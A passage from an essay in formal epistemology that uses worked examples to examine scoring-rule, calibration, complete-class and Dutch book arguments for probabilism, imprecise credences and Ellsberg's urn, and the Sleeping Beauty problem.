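Either way, her shortfall is half her Brier penalty. If both of them can also sell tickets, and she sells whenever the price is above x, her shortfall equals the whole penalty.

The urn game fits this result. Someone who switched from buying to selling at t pounds won an average of 0.29 − (t − 0.7)² pounds per draw, and someone who knew the colour of every ball in advance would have won an average of 0.50 pounds. The difference, 0.21 + (t − 0.7)², is the expected Brier penalty for a credence of t in red.

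Other ways of spreading the prices produce other scores. If m(q) measures how likely a price of q is, multiplied by how much is at stake at that price, the penalties are

∫ₓ¹ (1 − q)m(q) dq for a truth and ∫₀ˣ q·m(q) dq for a falsehood.

Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that this method yields every proper scoring rule, apart from uninteresting exceptions. For example, m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the logarithmic score, with a penalty of −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. A bettor who puts a share x of her wealth on the outcome that happens also gives up −ln x in logarithmic growth compared with someone who knew the result.

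*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) uses the theorem to explain which score suits which person. For someone deciding whether to insure a house against fire, the difference between credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal, so their score should give extra weight to low prices. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, it matters mostly whether their credence in rain is above or below about a half. The choice of score can also affect which evidence a person should collect. Suppose a fan has credence 0.5 that her team has won, and she can collect only one of two pieces of evidence. The first is certain to move her credence to either 0.75 or 0.25. The second has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. She should prefer the first if she uses the Brier score and the second if she uses the logarithmic score.

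The accuracy argument may not be independent of winnings. Suppose Cináed can buy a ticket on rain and another on no rain, each at a random price, and his cut-offs are 60p and 20p. On average he will end up 1p worse off than someone whose cut-offs are 70p and 30p, whether or not it rains. This is a kind of Dutch book, but because the prices are random, it needs no bookmaker and nobody has to know Cináed's credences. This argument still assumes that his cut-offs match his credences of 0.6 and 0.2. By Hedden's rule his cut-offs would be 75p and 25p, and no other pair would do better in both cases.

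Levinstein's derivation doesn't provide a separate argument for probabilism either. He assumes the person is already coherent, because otherwise she would be open to Dutch books, and then works out how she should value accuracy. Joyce's argument is independent of winnings only if there is some other reason to use a proper score.

### Why should the score be proper?

Whether incoherent credences are dominated depends on the scoring rule. Suppose someone will draw a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Under the absolute-distance score, a person with a credence of ⅓ in each colour has a penalty of ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in all three has a penalty of 1, so the incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones. Levinstein calls this verdict absurd, and it is hard to disagree, since the second person is certain that the ball will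 have none of the three possible colours. Yet absolute distance is a natural measure of how far a credence is from the truth, and the idea of accuracy alone does not rule it out.

In 1998 Joyce tried to exclude such measures with an axiom about averages. He argued that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either, because extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* reports Patrick Maher's objection that this reason supports only a weaker axiom, that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two. The weaker axiom does not exclude absolute distance, and Joyce's theorem fails without the stronger one.

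In 2009 Joyce argued for a different restriction, that a good score shouldn't let other credences dominate coherent ones, because any coherent credences could be the only rational response to some evidence. For example, a person might learn that those credences match the objective chances. Hájek replied that some propositions, such as those of ethics or mathematics, may not have chances. He also objected that Joyce protected only coherent credences from being dominated. A mischievous god could tell someone that the incoherent credences 0.6 and 0.2 are the only rational ones for her to have. If we dismiss this case because those credences are incoherent, we assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

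Propriety itself favours coherent people in the same way. Suppose Cináed works out his expected Brier penalty for stating x as his credence in rain. Using his own credences as weights, he gets

0.6(1 − x)² + 0.2x²,

which is lowest when x is 0.75. So by his own credences he does best to misreport them, and the number he should report is the price that Hedden's rule gives. The Brier score encourages honesty in people who are already coherent, but someone who doubts probabilism need not accept that as a reason to use it. In *The dialectics of accuracy arguments for probabilism*, Pruss considers a doubter who already has a way of making decisions with incoherent credences that avoids every Dutch book. He concludes that the accuracy arguments give her some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

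We can also measure accuracy by counting mistakes. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) proposes that credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. When a person must choose between two propositions and wants only to choose a true one, she may guess whichever she is more confident of. The guess counts for or against her only if one option is true and the other false. Suppose Anna has credence x that it will rain, and must guess between "it will rain" and "the next ball from this urn will be red", knowing the proportion of red balls. If we average over urns with every proportion from 0 to 1, her expected number of mistakes is (1 − x)²/2 if it rains and x²/2 if it doesn't. This is half the Brier penalty again, but no money is involved. Gabrielle Kerbel has shown more generally that averaging the quality of guesses over many forced choices yields a proper score.

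This makes the accuracy argument less dependent on betting than Levinstein's derivation suggests. But the argument still assumes that an incoherent person should guess whichever outcome she is more confident of. Suppose Cináed's credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, and 65% of the balls in the urn are red. Under this rule, he should guess red. A follower of Hedden might reply that he should guess rain, since he is three times as confident of rain as of no rain.

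Ajalloeian, in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that requiring proper scores begs the question, and drops the requirement. The replacement is an argument that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1982. For a wide class of scores, Lindley showed that no other credences dominate a person's own exactly when a certain formula turns hers into probabilities. The formula depends on the score. Suppose, for example, that the penalty is the cube of the distance from the truth. In the case of the three colours, a credence of ⅓ in each has a total penalty of about 0.37, but a credence of 0.414 in each has only about 0.34. So a person who uses this score should have credences that sum to 1.24. The formula

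x²/(x² + (1 − x)²)

turns each 0.414 back into ⅓. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends Lindley's argument to some non-classical logics.

If this is the best argument from accuracy, its conclusion is weaker than probabilism. A person's credences must correspond to a probability distribution but need not be one themselves. The football fan, who was 0.4 confident of a home win and 0.2 confident of a draw, could then defend a credence other than 0.6 in "home win or draw" if his scoring rule allowed it.

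### The calibration argument

Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony defended an argument that hardly depends on how we measure distance. It assumes that credences should aim at calibration, which means matching frequencies. Frequencies obey the probability axioms, so incoherent credences can't match them. For example, credences of 60% in rain and 20% in no rain can't both match, because if it rains on 60% of a set of days, it stays dry on 40% of them.

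But a credence can match a frequency and still be far from the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first of 1,000 coin tosses lands heads and the rest land tails. A credence of 0.001 that the first toss lands heads is then perfectly calibrated, even though it did. The argument also assumes that a rational person never gives up the possibility of a perfect result. By that standard, it would be irrational to prefer a certain £99 to a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing. The reference-class problem arises here too.

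### Should an incoherent person move?

Even people who accept only proper scores can disagree about which credences are better than Cináed's. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.69 in rain and 0.31 in dry weather dominate his, but under the logarithmic score they do worse than his if it rains. Credences of 0.71 and 0.29 dominate his under the logarithmic score, but under the Brier score they are no better than his if it stays dry. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 dominate his under both scores, but not under every proper score. Raising his credence in rain makes that credence less accurate if it stays dry, and under a score that gives this loss enough weight, the new pair does worse overall in that case.

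Aaron Bronfman concluded that Cináed might reasonably keep his credences. One reply is that his credences are defective as long as every acceptable score ranks some alternative as better, even if the alternative differs from score to score. This is not fully convincing, because a patient may have good reason to keep taking her medicine when her doctors all want to change it but each thinks the others' choices dangerous. Another reply is that each person has her own score, which determines the credences she should adopt. Levinstein's account could derive that score from the decisions she expects to face, but it brings practical considerations back into the argument.

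A different problem arises when a person's credences affect the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind-reader who controls whether a proposition is true. If someone has a credence of 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation, he makes it true, and her Brier penalty is only 0.05. If she has any other credences, he makes it false when her credence in it is above ½ and true otherwise, so her penalty is at least 0.25. Some coherent credences dominate hers, but she would become less accurate by adopting them. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that she should keep her incoherent credences, and they restrict probabilism to cases without such influence. That seems a modest concession, since Anna's opinion about rain doesn't affect the weather.

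People can also lower their penalties by having fewer opinions. Someone with a credence of ½ in rain and ½ in no rain has a total penalty of ½, and could halve it by forming no credence in "no rain". Averaging the penalties doesn't solve the problem, because then she would do best to have opinions only about tautologies. The dominance theorem avoids this difficulty by comparing only credences in the same propositions, but we might wonder why someone who cares only about accuracy should accept that restriction.

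Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson worry that a person's evidence may rule out the credences that dominate her own. Suppose she knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credence is 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails dominate hers, but every pair that dominates hers puts heads at some number other than 0.7. To be certain of becoming more accurate, she would have to contradict what she knows about the coin. Her credence in heads seems fine, so perhaps she should keep both credences.

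We can answer this by comparing expected penalties at the known chance. If the chance of heads is 0.7, her credences have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.51, while credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails have an expected penalty of 0.42. So she should keep her credence in heads and lower her credence in tails. Pettigrew proves more generally that if a person's credences break the axioms or disagree with known chances, some other credences have higher expected accuracy under every possible chance distribution. The theorem assumes that each possible chance distribution assigns probability 1 to being the true one. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't explain why she should defer to the chances. Meacham also questions whether arguments of this kind can justify the rules about evidence by appeal to accuracy alone.

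## Must good bets fit a single probability distribution?

The Dutch book and accuracy arguments start from a person's credences and treat them as prices or forecasts, whereas the complete class theorem starts only from the payoffs of the betting policies available to her. The theorem is the most general result supporting the as-if claim, and it is part of the decision theory that the statistician Abraham Wald presented in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949).

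Suppose Anna knows that an urn of 100 balls holds either 70 red balls or 30. She draws one ball and puts it back. She may then buy or sell, for 50p, one ticket that pays £1 if the next ball is red, or do nothing. With 70 red balls, buying gains her 20p on average and selling loses her 20p. With 30, the reverse is true. If she buys after seeing red and sells after seeing black, her average gain with 70 red balls is 0.7 × 20p − 0.3 × 20p = 8p, and it is the same with 30.

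| Policy | Average gain if 70 are red | Average gain if 30 are red | Weight on "70 red" that makes it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | +20p | −20p | 0.7 or more |
| Buy after red, else do nothing | +14p | −6p | exactly 0.7 |
| Buy after red, sell after black | +8p | +8p | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Sell after black, else do nothing | −6p | +14p | exactly 0.3 |
| Always sell | −20p | +20p | 0.3 or less |
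| Never bet | 0p | 0p | none |

One policy beats another if it pays at least as much in both states of the urn and more in at least one. Following the colour of the ball beats never betting. No policy beats any of the first five, and each of those five has the highest expected payoff for some weighting of the two states. Wald's theorem is that every unbeaten policy has the highest expected payoff for some weighting of the states when there are finitely many states and the bettor may choose between policies at random.

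### Why some weighting fits

We can plot each policy as a point, with its payoff in one state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the other on the vertical axis. If Anna tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, her average payoffs lie halfway between their points. By biasing the coin, she can get any other point on the line joining them. The policies and their mixtures therefore form a convex shape, as the weighted averages of truth values did in the geometrical proof of the Dutch book theorem.

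Now take a policy that no other policy or mixture beats. The points that would pay more in both states fill the region above it and to its right, and this region doesn't overlap the shape. A straight line through the policy's point can therefore separate the two. The line has an equation of the form

wx + (1 − w)y = k,

where x and y are the payoffs in the two states. Its slope gives the weight w. Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then slope upwards and cut into the region it is supposed to avoid. Every point of the shape lies on or below the line, so no policy has a higher average payoff under these weights. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, notes that this part of the theorem needs no further assumption about the shape.

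The theorem doesn't determine which weighting Anna should use. She passes the test equally well whether she always buys, like someone at least 70% confident that the urn is mostly red, or always sells, like someone at least 70% confident of the opposite. An observer also can't always work out the weighting from the policy. Following the colour of the ball fits every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, whereas buying after red and otherwise doing nothing fits only 0.7. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* draws the same distinction among statistical estimates, some of which fit only one weighting while others fit uncountably many.

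An unbeaten policy can also be a bad replacement for a beaten one. If Anna switches from never betting to always buying and the urn is mostly black, she will lose 20p a time. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that a statistician can defend a beaten rule by saying that nobody has identified the rule that beats it, though he advises against using this defence with a client.

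### What the theorem assumes

Mixtures matter because they can beat a policy that no single policy beats. Suppose Anna must buy, sell, or pay 5p to be excused, and can't look at the ball first. Neither buying nor selling beats paying the 5p, since each might lose her 20p. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide between buying and selling, she breaks even on average in both states. No weighting makes paying the 5p best, so the theorem would be false without mixtures.

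Anna therefore has to value a coin toss between two policies at its average payoff, so she must already accept some probabilistic reasoning. In the urn example she also needs the average gains within each state, which come from the known proportions of balls. Someone who rejected all such averages could reject the theorem's standard for comparing policies.

Rougier states the theorem with weights that are all above zero. That is correct for mixtures of finitely many policies, but in other cases a weight may have to be zero. Under the Brier score, stating a credence of 1 in rain is the only way to avoid any penalty when it rains, so no other statement beats it. But it is best only if all the weight is on rain.

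With infinitely many states, an unbeaten policy may fit no probability distribution. When the errors in measuring a length follow the normal distribution, no other estimate has a lower average squared error at every possible length than the mean of the measurements does. The only weighting that fits this policy is spread evenly over all lengths from minus infinity to infinity. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, which must sum to 1.

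### A buying price and a selling price

Flora buys tickets on rain only below 30p and sells them only above 60p. The gap between her prices doesn't come from having little money, as Ben's does. It stays the same however small the stakes are, so she has no fair price for the ticket.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, de Finetti in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory without it in 1991. In Walley's theory, a person has a lower price, the most she would pay for a bet, and an upper price, the least she would sell it for. If the two are equal, that price is her fair price.

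No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against Flora, because a coherent person whose credence in rain is 0.45 would accept every deal Flora accepts, and coherent people are safe from Dutch books.

Her prices still have to be consistent with one another. If she sells a ticket on rain for 60p, she gains 60p if it stays dry and loses 40p if it rains. Buying a ticket on no rain for 40p has the same results, so her lower price for that ticket should be 40p. Her lower prices for rain and no rain then sum to 70p, although the two tickets together are certain to pay £1. For lower prices, the addition rule becomes an inequality. If A and B exclude each other, the lower price of "A or B" must be at least the sum of the lower prices of A and B.

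The Dutch book theorem also has a counterpart here. A person's buying prices are coherent in Walley's sense exactly when they are the lowest prices that some set of probability distributions would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. Flora buys only if every member approves. Her prices don't fully determine the committee, since two members with credences of 0.3 and 0.6 would give the same prices as a committee with a member at every credence from 0.3 to 0.6.

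An imprecise credence is a state of belief represented by a set of probability distributions. Defenders of imprecise credences think that some evidence calls for them. In an example from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why 54%, 18% or any other exact number would be the right credence that the next object will be toothpaste. In statistics, *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin 2025) represents total ignorance by saying that the probability of each open hypothesis is "between 0 and 1". It cites a theorem that any method of turning data into a precise continuous distribution over an unknown quantity will often give a high probability to some false hypothesis.

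Although Flora is safe from Dutch books, Wald's theorem can still be used to criticise her policy. Suppose a machine offers her one chance to buy or sell a ticket on rain, at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and £1. On average she gains 17.5p if it rains and 27.5p if it doesn't. Someone who buys below 45p and sells above it gains an average of 19.75p and 29.75p, which is 2.25p more in each case. The extra profit comes from trading at the prices between 30p and 60p that Flora turns down, buying at 37.5p on average and selling at 52.5p. Any single cut-off from about 43p to 47p beats Flora's policy whether or not it rains, but a cut-off of 30p or 60p does not, so picking an arbitrary number from her range doesn't guarantee an improvement.

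### Ellsberg's urn

Many people nevertheless seem to price bets as Flora does. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

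Ellsberg found that people very often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. The first choice requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. This conflict doesn't depend on how people value money, because every bet has the same two prizes.

A set of distributions does better because it can give red a probability of exactly 1/3 while letting the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3.

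| Winning colours | Range of probabilities | Lower price of a $100 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Someone who picks the ticket whose lower price is higher will choose as Ellsberg's respondents did. Ellsberg thought they were responding both to how likely each colour seemed and to the "ambiguity" of their information, meaning roughly how little they could rely on it.

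Ellsberg was arguing against the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved that choices obeying certain axioms of rationality must fit a probability distribution. Ellsberg reports that several sophisticated people, including Savage, still preferred their original choices after thinking about the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects, though some experiments suggest it is rarer than people think. It also mentions a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people may suspect whoever offers a bet of having arranged the odds against them. A person with precise credences could share that suspicion.

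A person can also lose money by making these choices one at a time. Suppose she holds the tickets on black and on "red or yellow" for the same draw. Together they are certain to pay $100. If she values each ticket separately by its lower price, she will pay $1 to swap the first for a ticket on red, and another $1 to swap the second for a ticket on "black or yellow". Her new tickets are also certain to pay $100 together, so she has spent $2 for nothing. She could have avoided this by considering both tickets at once.

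### Elga's two bets

Elga turns this sort of waste into an argument that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. Sally cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She knows that she will get two offers, one straight after the other, and that her opinion about rain won't change in between:

- Bet A loses her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't.

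Taking both guarantees her $5. She may reasonably take only one, for example Bet B if she is sure it will rain. But Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both, since she would get nothing instead of a sure $5.

If Sally's credence in rain is p, Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B has one of 25p − 10. The first is positive when p is below 0.6 and the second when p is above 0.4, so every precise credence favours at least one of the bets. But suppose her credence is imprecise and runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Across that range, the expected gain from Bet A falls from $12.50 to −$5, and that from Bet B rises from −$7.50 to $10. The natural rule, which Lennertz (2022) calls Permissive in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, lets her act on any credence in her range. She may refuse Bet A by using 0.8 and then refuse Bet B by using 0.1. Flora has the same problem, since she would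 refuse to sell a ticket on rain for 50 pence and refuse to buy one for 40 pence, although the two deals together would earn her 10 pence.

Some defenders of imprecise credences, including Isaac Levi, accept that refusing both bets can be rational. Elga admits he has no further argument against them and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. I find his verdict that refusing both is irrational convincing for someone who knows both offers are coming and can remember what she has just refused.

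Stricter rules have their own problems. Sally could always use the midpoint of her range, 0.45, and would then take both bets. But she would have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and if the evidence can't justify an exact credence, it is strange that it would justify an exact price. The midpoint rule can also lead to a Dutch book. Suppose one of three horses is certain to win, and someone's credence in each horse winning runs from 0 to 1. She will pay 50p for a £1 ticket on each horse, spending £1.50 to get back £1. In a later correction, Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that people who follow this rule need not bet like anyone with precise credences.

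Elga also considers a rule under which a person's actions narrow her credence. After refusing Bet A, Sally's range would shrink to between 0.6 and 0.8, so she would take Bet B. But the rule would also require a person who put on a rain poncho to become more confident of rain merely because she was wearing it.

### Plans, vagueness and second thoughts

Perhaps Sally can keep her imprecise credence if she resolves to take Bet B after refusing Bet A, much as the cautious bettor offered Samuelson's hundred bets could resolve to take them all. Elga objects by comparing her with a Sally who was never offered Bet A. Sally cares only about money, and taking or refusing Bet B has the same monetary consequences in both cases, so he thinks rationality must require the same of her in each. He says a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same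 objection to a rule that forbids refusing both bets without forbidding either refusal.

It is hard to fault Sally's second refusal, because the guaranteed $5 is already gone by then. But she can protect herself at the first choice by taking Bet A. She will then end up with either that bet alone or a certain $5, and no other combination beats either of those in both kinds of weather. If she knows that Bet B is coming and doubts that she would take it after refusing Bet A, she has a reason to take Bet A that she would lack if it were the only offer. Refusing Bet A has different consequences in these two cases, so Elga's comparison doesn't count against this reply.

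Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness. On a common account of vagueness, a claim is definitely true if it is true on every way of making the vague terms precise. Whichever precise credence we pick, Sally should take at least one bet, so it would be definitely irrational to refuse both, even though there may be no definite answer to which one she should take. Elga's verdict that refusing both is irrational therefore doesn't require credences to be precise.

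Moss proposes that a person with an imprecise credence must, on each occasion, identify with one precise credence in her range and act on it, though she may identify with a different one later. Moss thinks people usually can't switch quickly, so someone who refused both of Elga's bets within a minute would typically be irrational. She thinks refusing both can be reasonable if more time passes between them.

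In Moss's example, which Lennertz quotes, you can't tell whether your elderly mother would be happier living with you or with your sister in a distant city. You decide she would probably be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets, which she could use, for 5,000 air miles. The next morning you have second thoughts and refuse to trade 5,000 air miles, which you would need for visits, for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have left you one bus ticket better off. Moss thinks you were still rational, even if you knew both offers were coming, because people can change their minds without new evidence.

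Lennertz says that identifying with a credence means accepting a claim about probability, in the sense of using it as a premise when deciding what to do. A person can accept in this sense that the probability of rain is 0.45 without being 0.45 confident that it will rain. Each of your choices about the bus tickets then fits some precise credence, but no single credence fits both, because making both trades would have left you with an extra ticket wherever your mother lived.

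## When does the best betting price differ from the credence?

A bookmaker sells tickets that pay £1 if a fair coin lands heads. He has one unusual rule, which he explains to every customer: if the coin lands tails, he charges for the ticket twice. Anna and the bookmaker both have a credence of ½ in heads. At a listed price of q pounds, Anna gains 1 − q on heads and loses 2q on tails, so her expected gain is

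½(1 − q) − ½(2q) = ½ − 1.5q,

which is zero when q is ⅓. If 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads, a customer who pays 50p each time loses £250, and one who pays a third of a pound breaks even.

This is no reason to think the coin is biased. If Anna's credence in heads is p and the bookmaker charges her k times when the coin lands tails, her break-even price is p/(p + k(1 − p)). A price of about 33p therefore fits a credence of ⅓ with an ordinary bookmaker, ½ with this one, who charges twice, and ⅔ with one who charges four times. An observer who knows the price but not the terms can't work out her credence.

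### Sleeping Beauty

People disagree about whether something like double charging occurs in the much-discussed Sleeping Beauty problem. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put someone, usually called Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget the first awakening. She knows all this, and every awakening feels the same. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

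Halfers say ½, because Beauty had that credence on Sunday and has learned nothing new: she always knew she would wake at least once. Thirders say ⅓. One of their arguments, which Elga gives, is that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. Over 1,000 runs with 500 heads, she wakes 1,500 times and 500 of her tickets pay, so she breaks even at a third of a pound per ticket. If the bookmaker settles only Monday's ticket, she pays for 1,000 tickets and 500 of them pay, so she breaks even at 50p. Halfers and thirders both accept this arithmetic. To get from either price to a credence, we first have to decide whether a tails run should count twice, and we can't decide that from the winnings.

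Scoring rules don't settle it either. If we add up the Brier penalties for a credence of x in heads across all the awakenings in a run, the expected total is ½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²), which is lowest at x = ⅓. If we count one penalty per run, the expected penalty is lowest at x = ½.

Ramsey defined a degree of belief by the action that would be best over n repetitions, so his definition also depends on whether a repetition is a toss or an awakening. He didn't have to say which, because the two never differ in his examples. He did remark that we may have to suppose the person remembers none of the earlier repetitions, which is Beauty's situation on Tuesday.

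Elga's main argument for ⅓ doesn't rely on frequencies or bets. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since the two awakenings are indistinguishable. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be ½, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. So "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" should each have credence ⅓. Many halfers reject the second step. If Beauty's credences in the three possibilities are ½, ¼ and ¼, then learning that it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

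### Hitchcock's Dutch book

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock used a Dutch book to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be ⅓ when she wakes. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb describe a bookmaker who offers Beauty two kinds of even-money bet: £15 on tails on Sunday, and £10 on heads each time she wakes. He sleeps and wakes when she does and takes the same drug, so he never knows more than she does. If her credence in heads stays at ½ and her bets match it, she accepts every offer.

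| Result | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | no bet | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

If Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads falls to ⅓ when she wakes, she will risk £10 on heads only if she stands to win at least £20. Suppose she bets y on tails at even money on Sunday, then stakes x on heads at each awakening to win 2x. Her net gain is 2x − y if the coin lands heads and y − 2x if it lands tails. These can't both be losses, because one is the negative of the other.

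*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* cites Joseph Halpern's result that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against thirders too. But the Dutch book requires the bookmaker to offer a bet on Monday but not on Tuesday. If Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to ½ and she refuses the bet.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, had serious worries about Hitchcock's argument and constructed a different Dutch book for the same conclusion. Their bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the second bet. Suppose she sells a ticket on heads for 50p on Sunday. If her credence in heads rises to ⅔ when she hears that it is Monday, she will buy the ticket back for about 67p and lose about 17p however the coin lands. As *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential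 Decision Theorists* (2017) points out, this Dutch book doesn't work against "double-halfers", who keep a credence of ½ before and after they learn the day.

### Bets that are real only some of the time

Bradley and Leitgeb agree with Hitchcock that Beauty is safe only if she bets as if her credence in heads were ⅓, but they deny that this should be her credence. In one of their examples, someone offers you a bet that a fair coin has landed heads. If it has, a trickster has replaced all the money with perfect forgeries. You should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can win only worthless paper and lose only real money. But your credence in heads should still be ½, since you would get the same offer either way.

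In another example, you will seem to get two even-money bets on heads, one after the other. If the coin has landed tails, both are real. If it has landed heads, you hallucinate one of them, and you can't tell which. At either stage, you have a ½ chance of losing the stake, a ¼ chance of winning the same amount, and a ¼ chance that there is no bet, so you would lose a quarter of the stake on average. The break-even price for a ticket that pays £1 on heads is a third of a pound, although your credence in heads is still ½.

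According to Bradley and Leitgeb, replacing the hallucination with sleep and adding amnesia is enough to get Sleeping Beauty. In all three cases, the size or existence of the bet depends on how the coin lands, and the bettor can't detect this when she gets the offer. They challenge Hitchcock to find something that Beauty knows but the person who may be hallucinating doesn't.

A thirder could answer that in the hallucination case, three of the four possibilities involve a real bet, and the coin has landed heads in only one of those three. So your credence in heads, supposing that this bet is real, is ⅓. You don't know that it is real, but Beauty knows that hers is, because she is awake. A halfer will reply that she knew on Sunday that she would wake and get a real bet, which returns them to their original disagreement about whether she learns anything by waking. The double-charging bookmaker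 is a clearer example, because all his bets are real and no supposition of this kind changes Anna's credence to ⅓.

### Betting for both days

Beauty's two awakenings are so alike that she can expect to make the same choice at each. Whether this should affect her price depends on her decision theory. Under causal decision theory, a person judges an act by what it would bring about, and under evidential decision theory, by what she should expect if she performs it. If Beauty buys a ticket and the coin has landed tails, she doesn't cause herself to buy another on the other day, but her choice is strong evidence that she does. An evidential halfer therefore prices the ticket as if the bookmaker charged her twice on tails. The table below gives the most that each kind of Beauty would pay for a £1 ticket on heads.

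| Credence and decision theory | Bookmaker settles every ticket | Bookmaker settles only Monday's |
|---|---|---|
| ½, causal | 50p | 67p |
| ½, evidential | 33p | 50p |
| ⅓, causal | 33p | 50p |
| ⅓, evidential | 20p | 33p |
| Break-even price | 33p | 50p |

The evidential halfer and the causal thirder both pay the break-even price under either rule, so nobody could tell from these bets which of them Beauty was. The causal halfer and the evidential thirder both get the price wrong. Correspondingly, R. A. Briggs proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are safe from Dutch books, while causal halfers and evidential thirders aren't. Hitchcock's book works only against causal halfers, since an evidential halfer would refuse the £10 bets on waking. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, mention a suggestion that Bradley and Leitgeb's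 argument about Beauty tacitly assumes evidential decision theory. This seems right, since Bradley and Leitgeb add the Monday and Tuesday bets together, as an evidential theorist would.

The choice of decision theory is controversial. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends a credence of ½ and argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* instead suggests using variants of the problem to decide between causal and evidential decision theory.

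Reinvesting the winnings doesn't separate the two successful bettors either. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, lets Beauty stake a fraction b of her wealth on tails, at even money, every time she wakes. A run with heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b, and a run with tails multiplies it by (1 + b)². Whether she averages over runs with a probability of ½ for heads or over awakenings with a probability of ⅓, she has to maximise

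ln(1 − b) + 2 ln(1 + b),

apart from a constant factor, and the best stake is a third of her wealth. Abramowitz also proves that a halfer who wants growth is open to a Dutch book and a thirder isn't. But the halfer in this proof judges each waking bet as if it were the only one. A halfer who remembered that tails brings two bets would use the calculation over runs and stake a third.

### When the wrong credence wins more

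In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) shows that the credence that wins the most money can be clearly wrong, even if everyone agrees on which winnings to count. In his example, Beauty always wakes on three days, each time with no memory of the others, and presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist and believes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right today raises her total from nothing to $100. So she presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would have given her $200.

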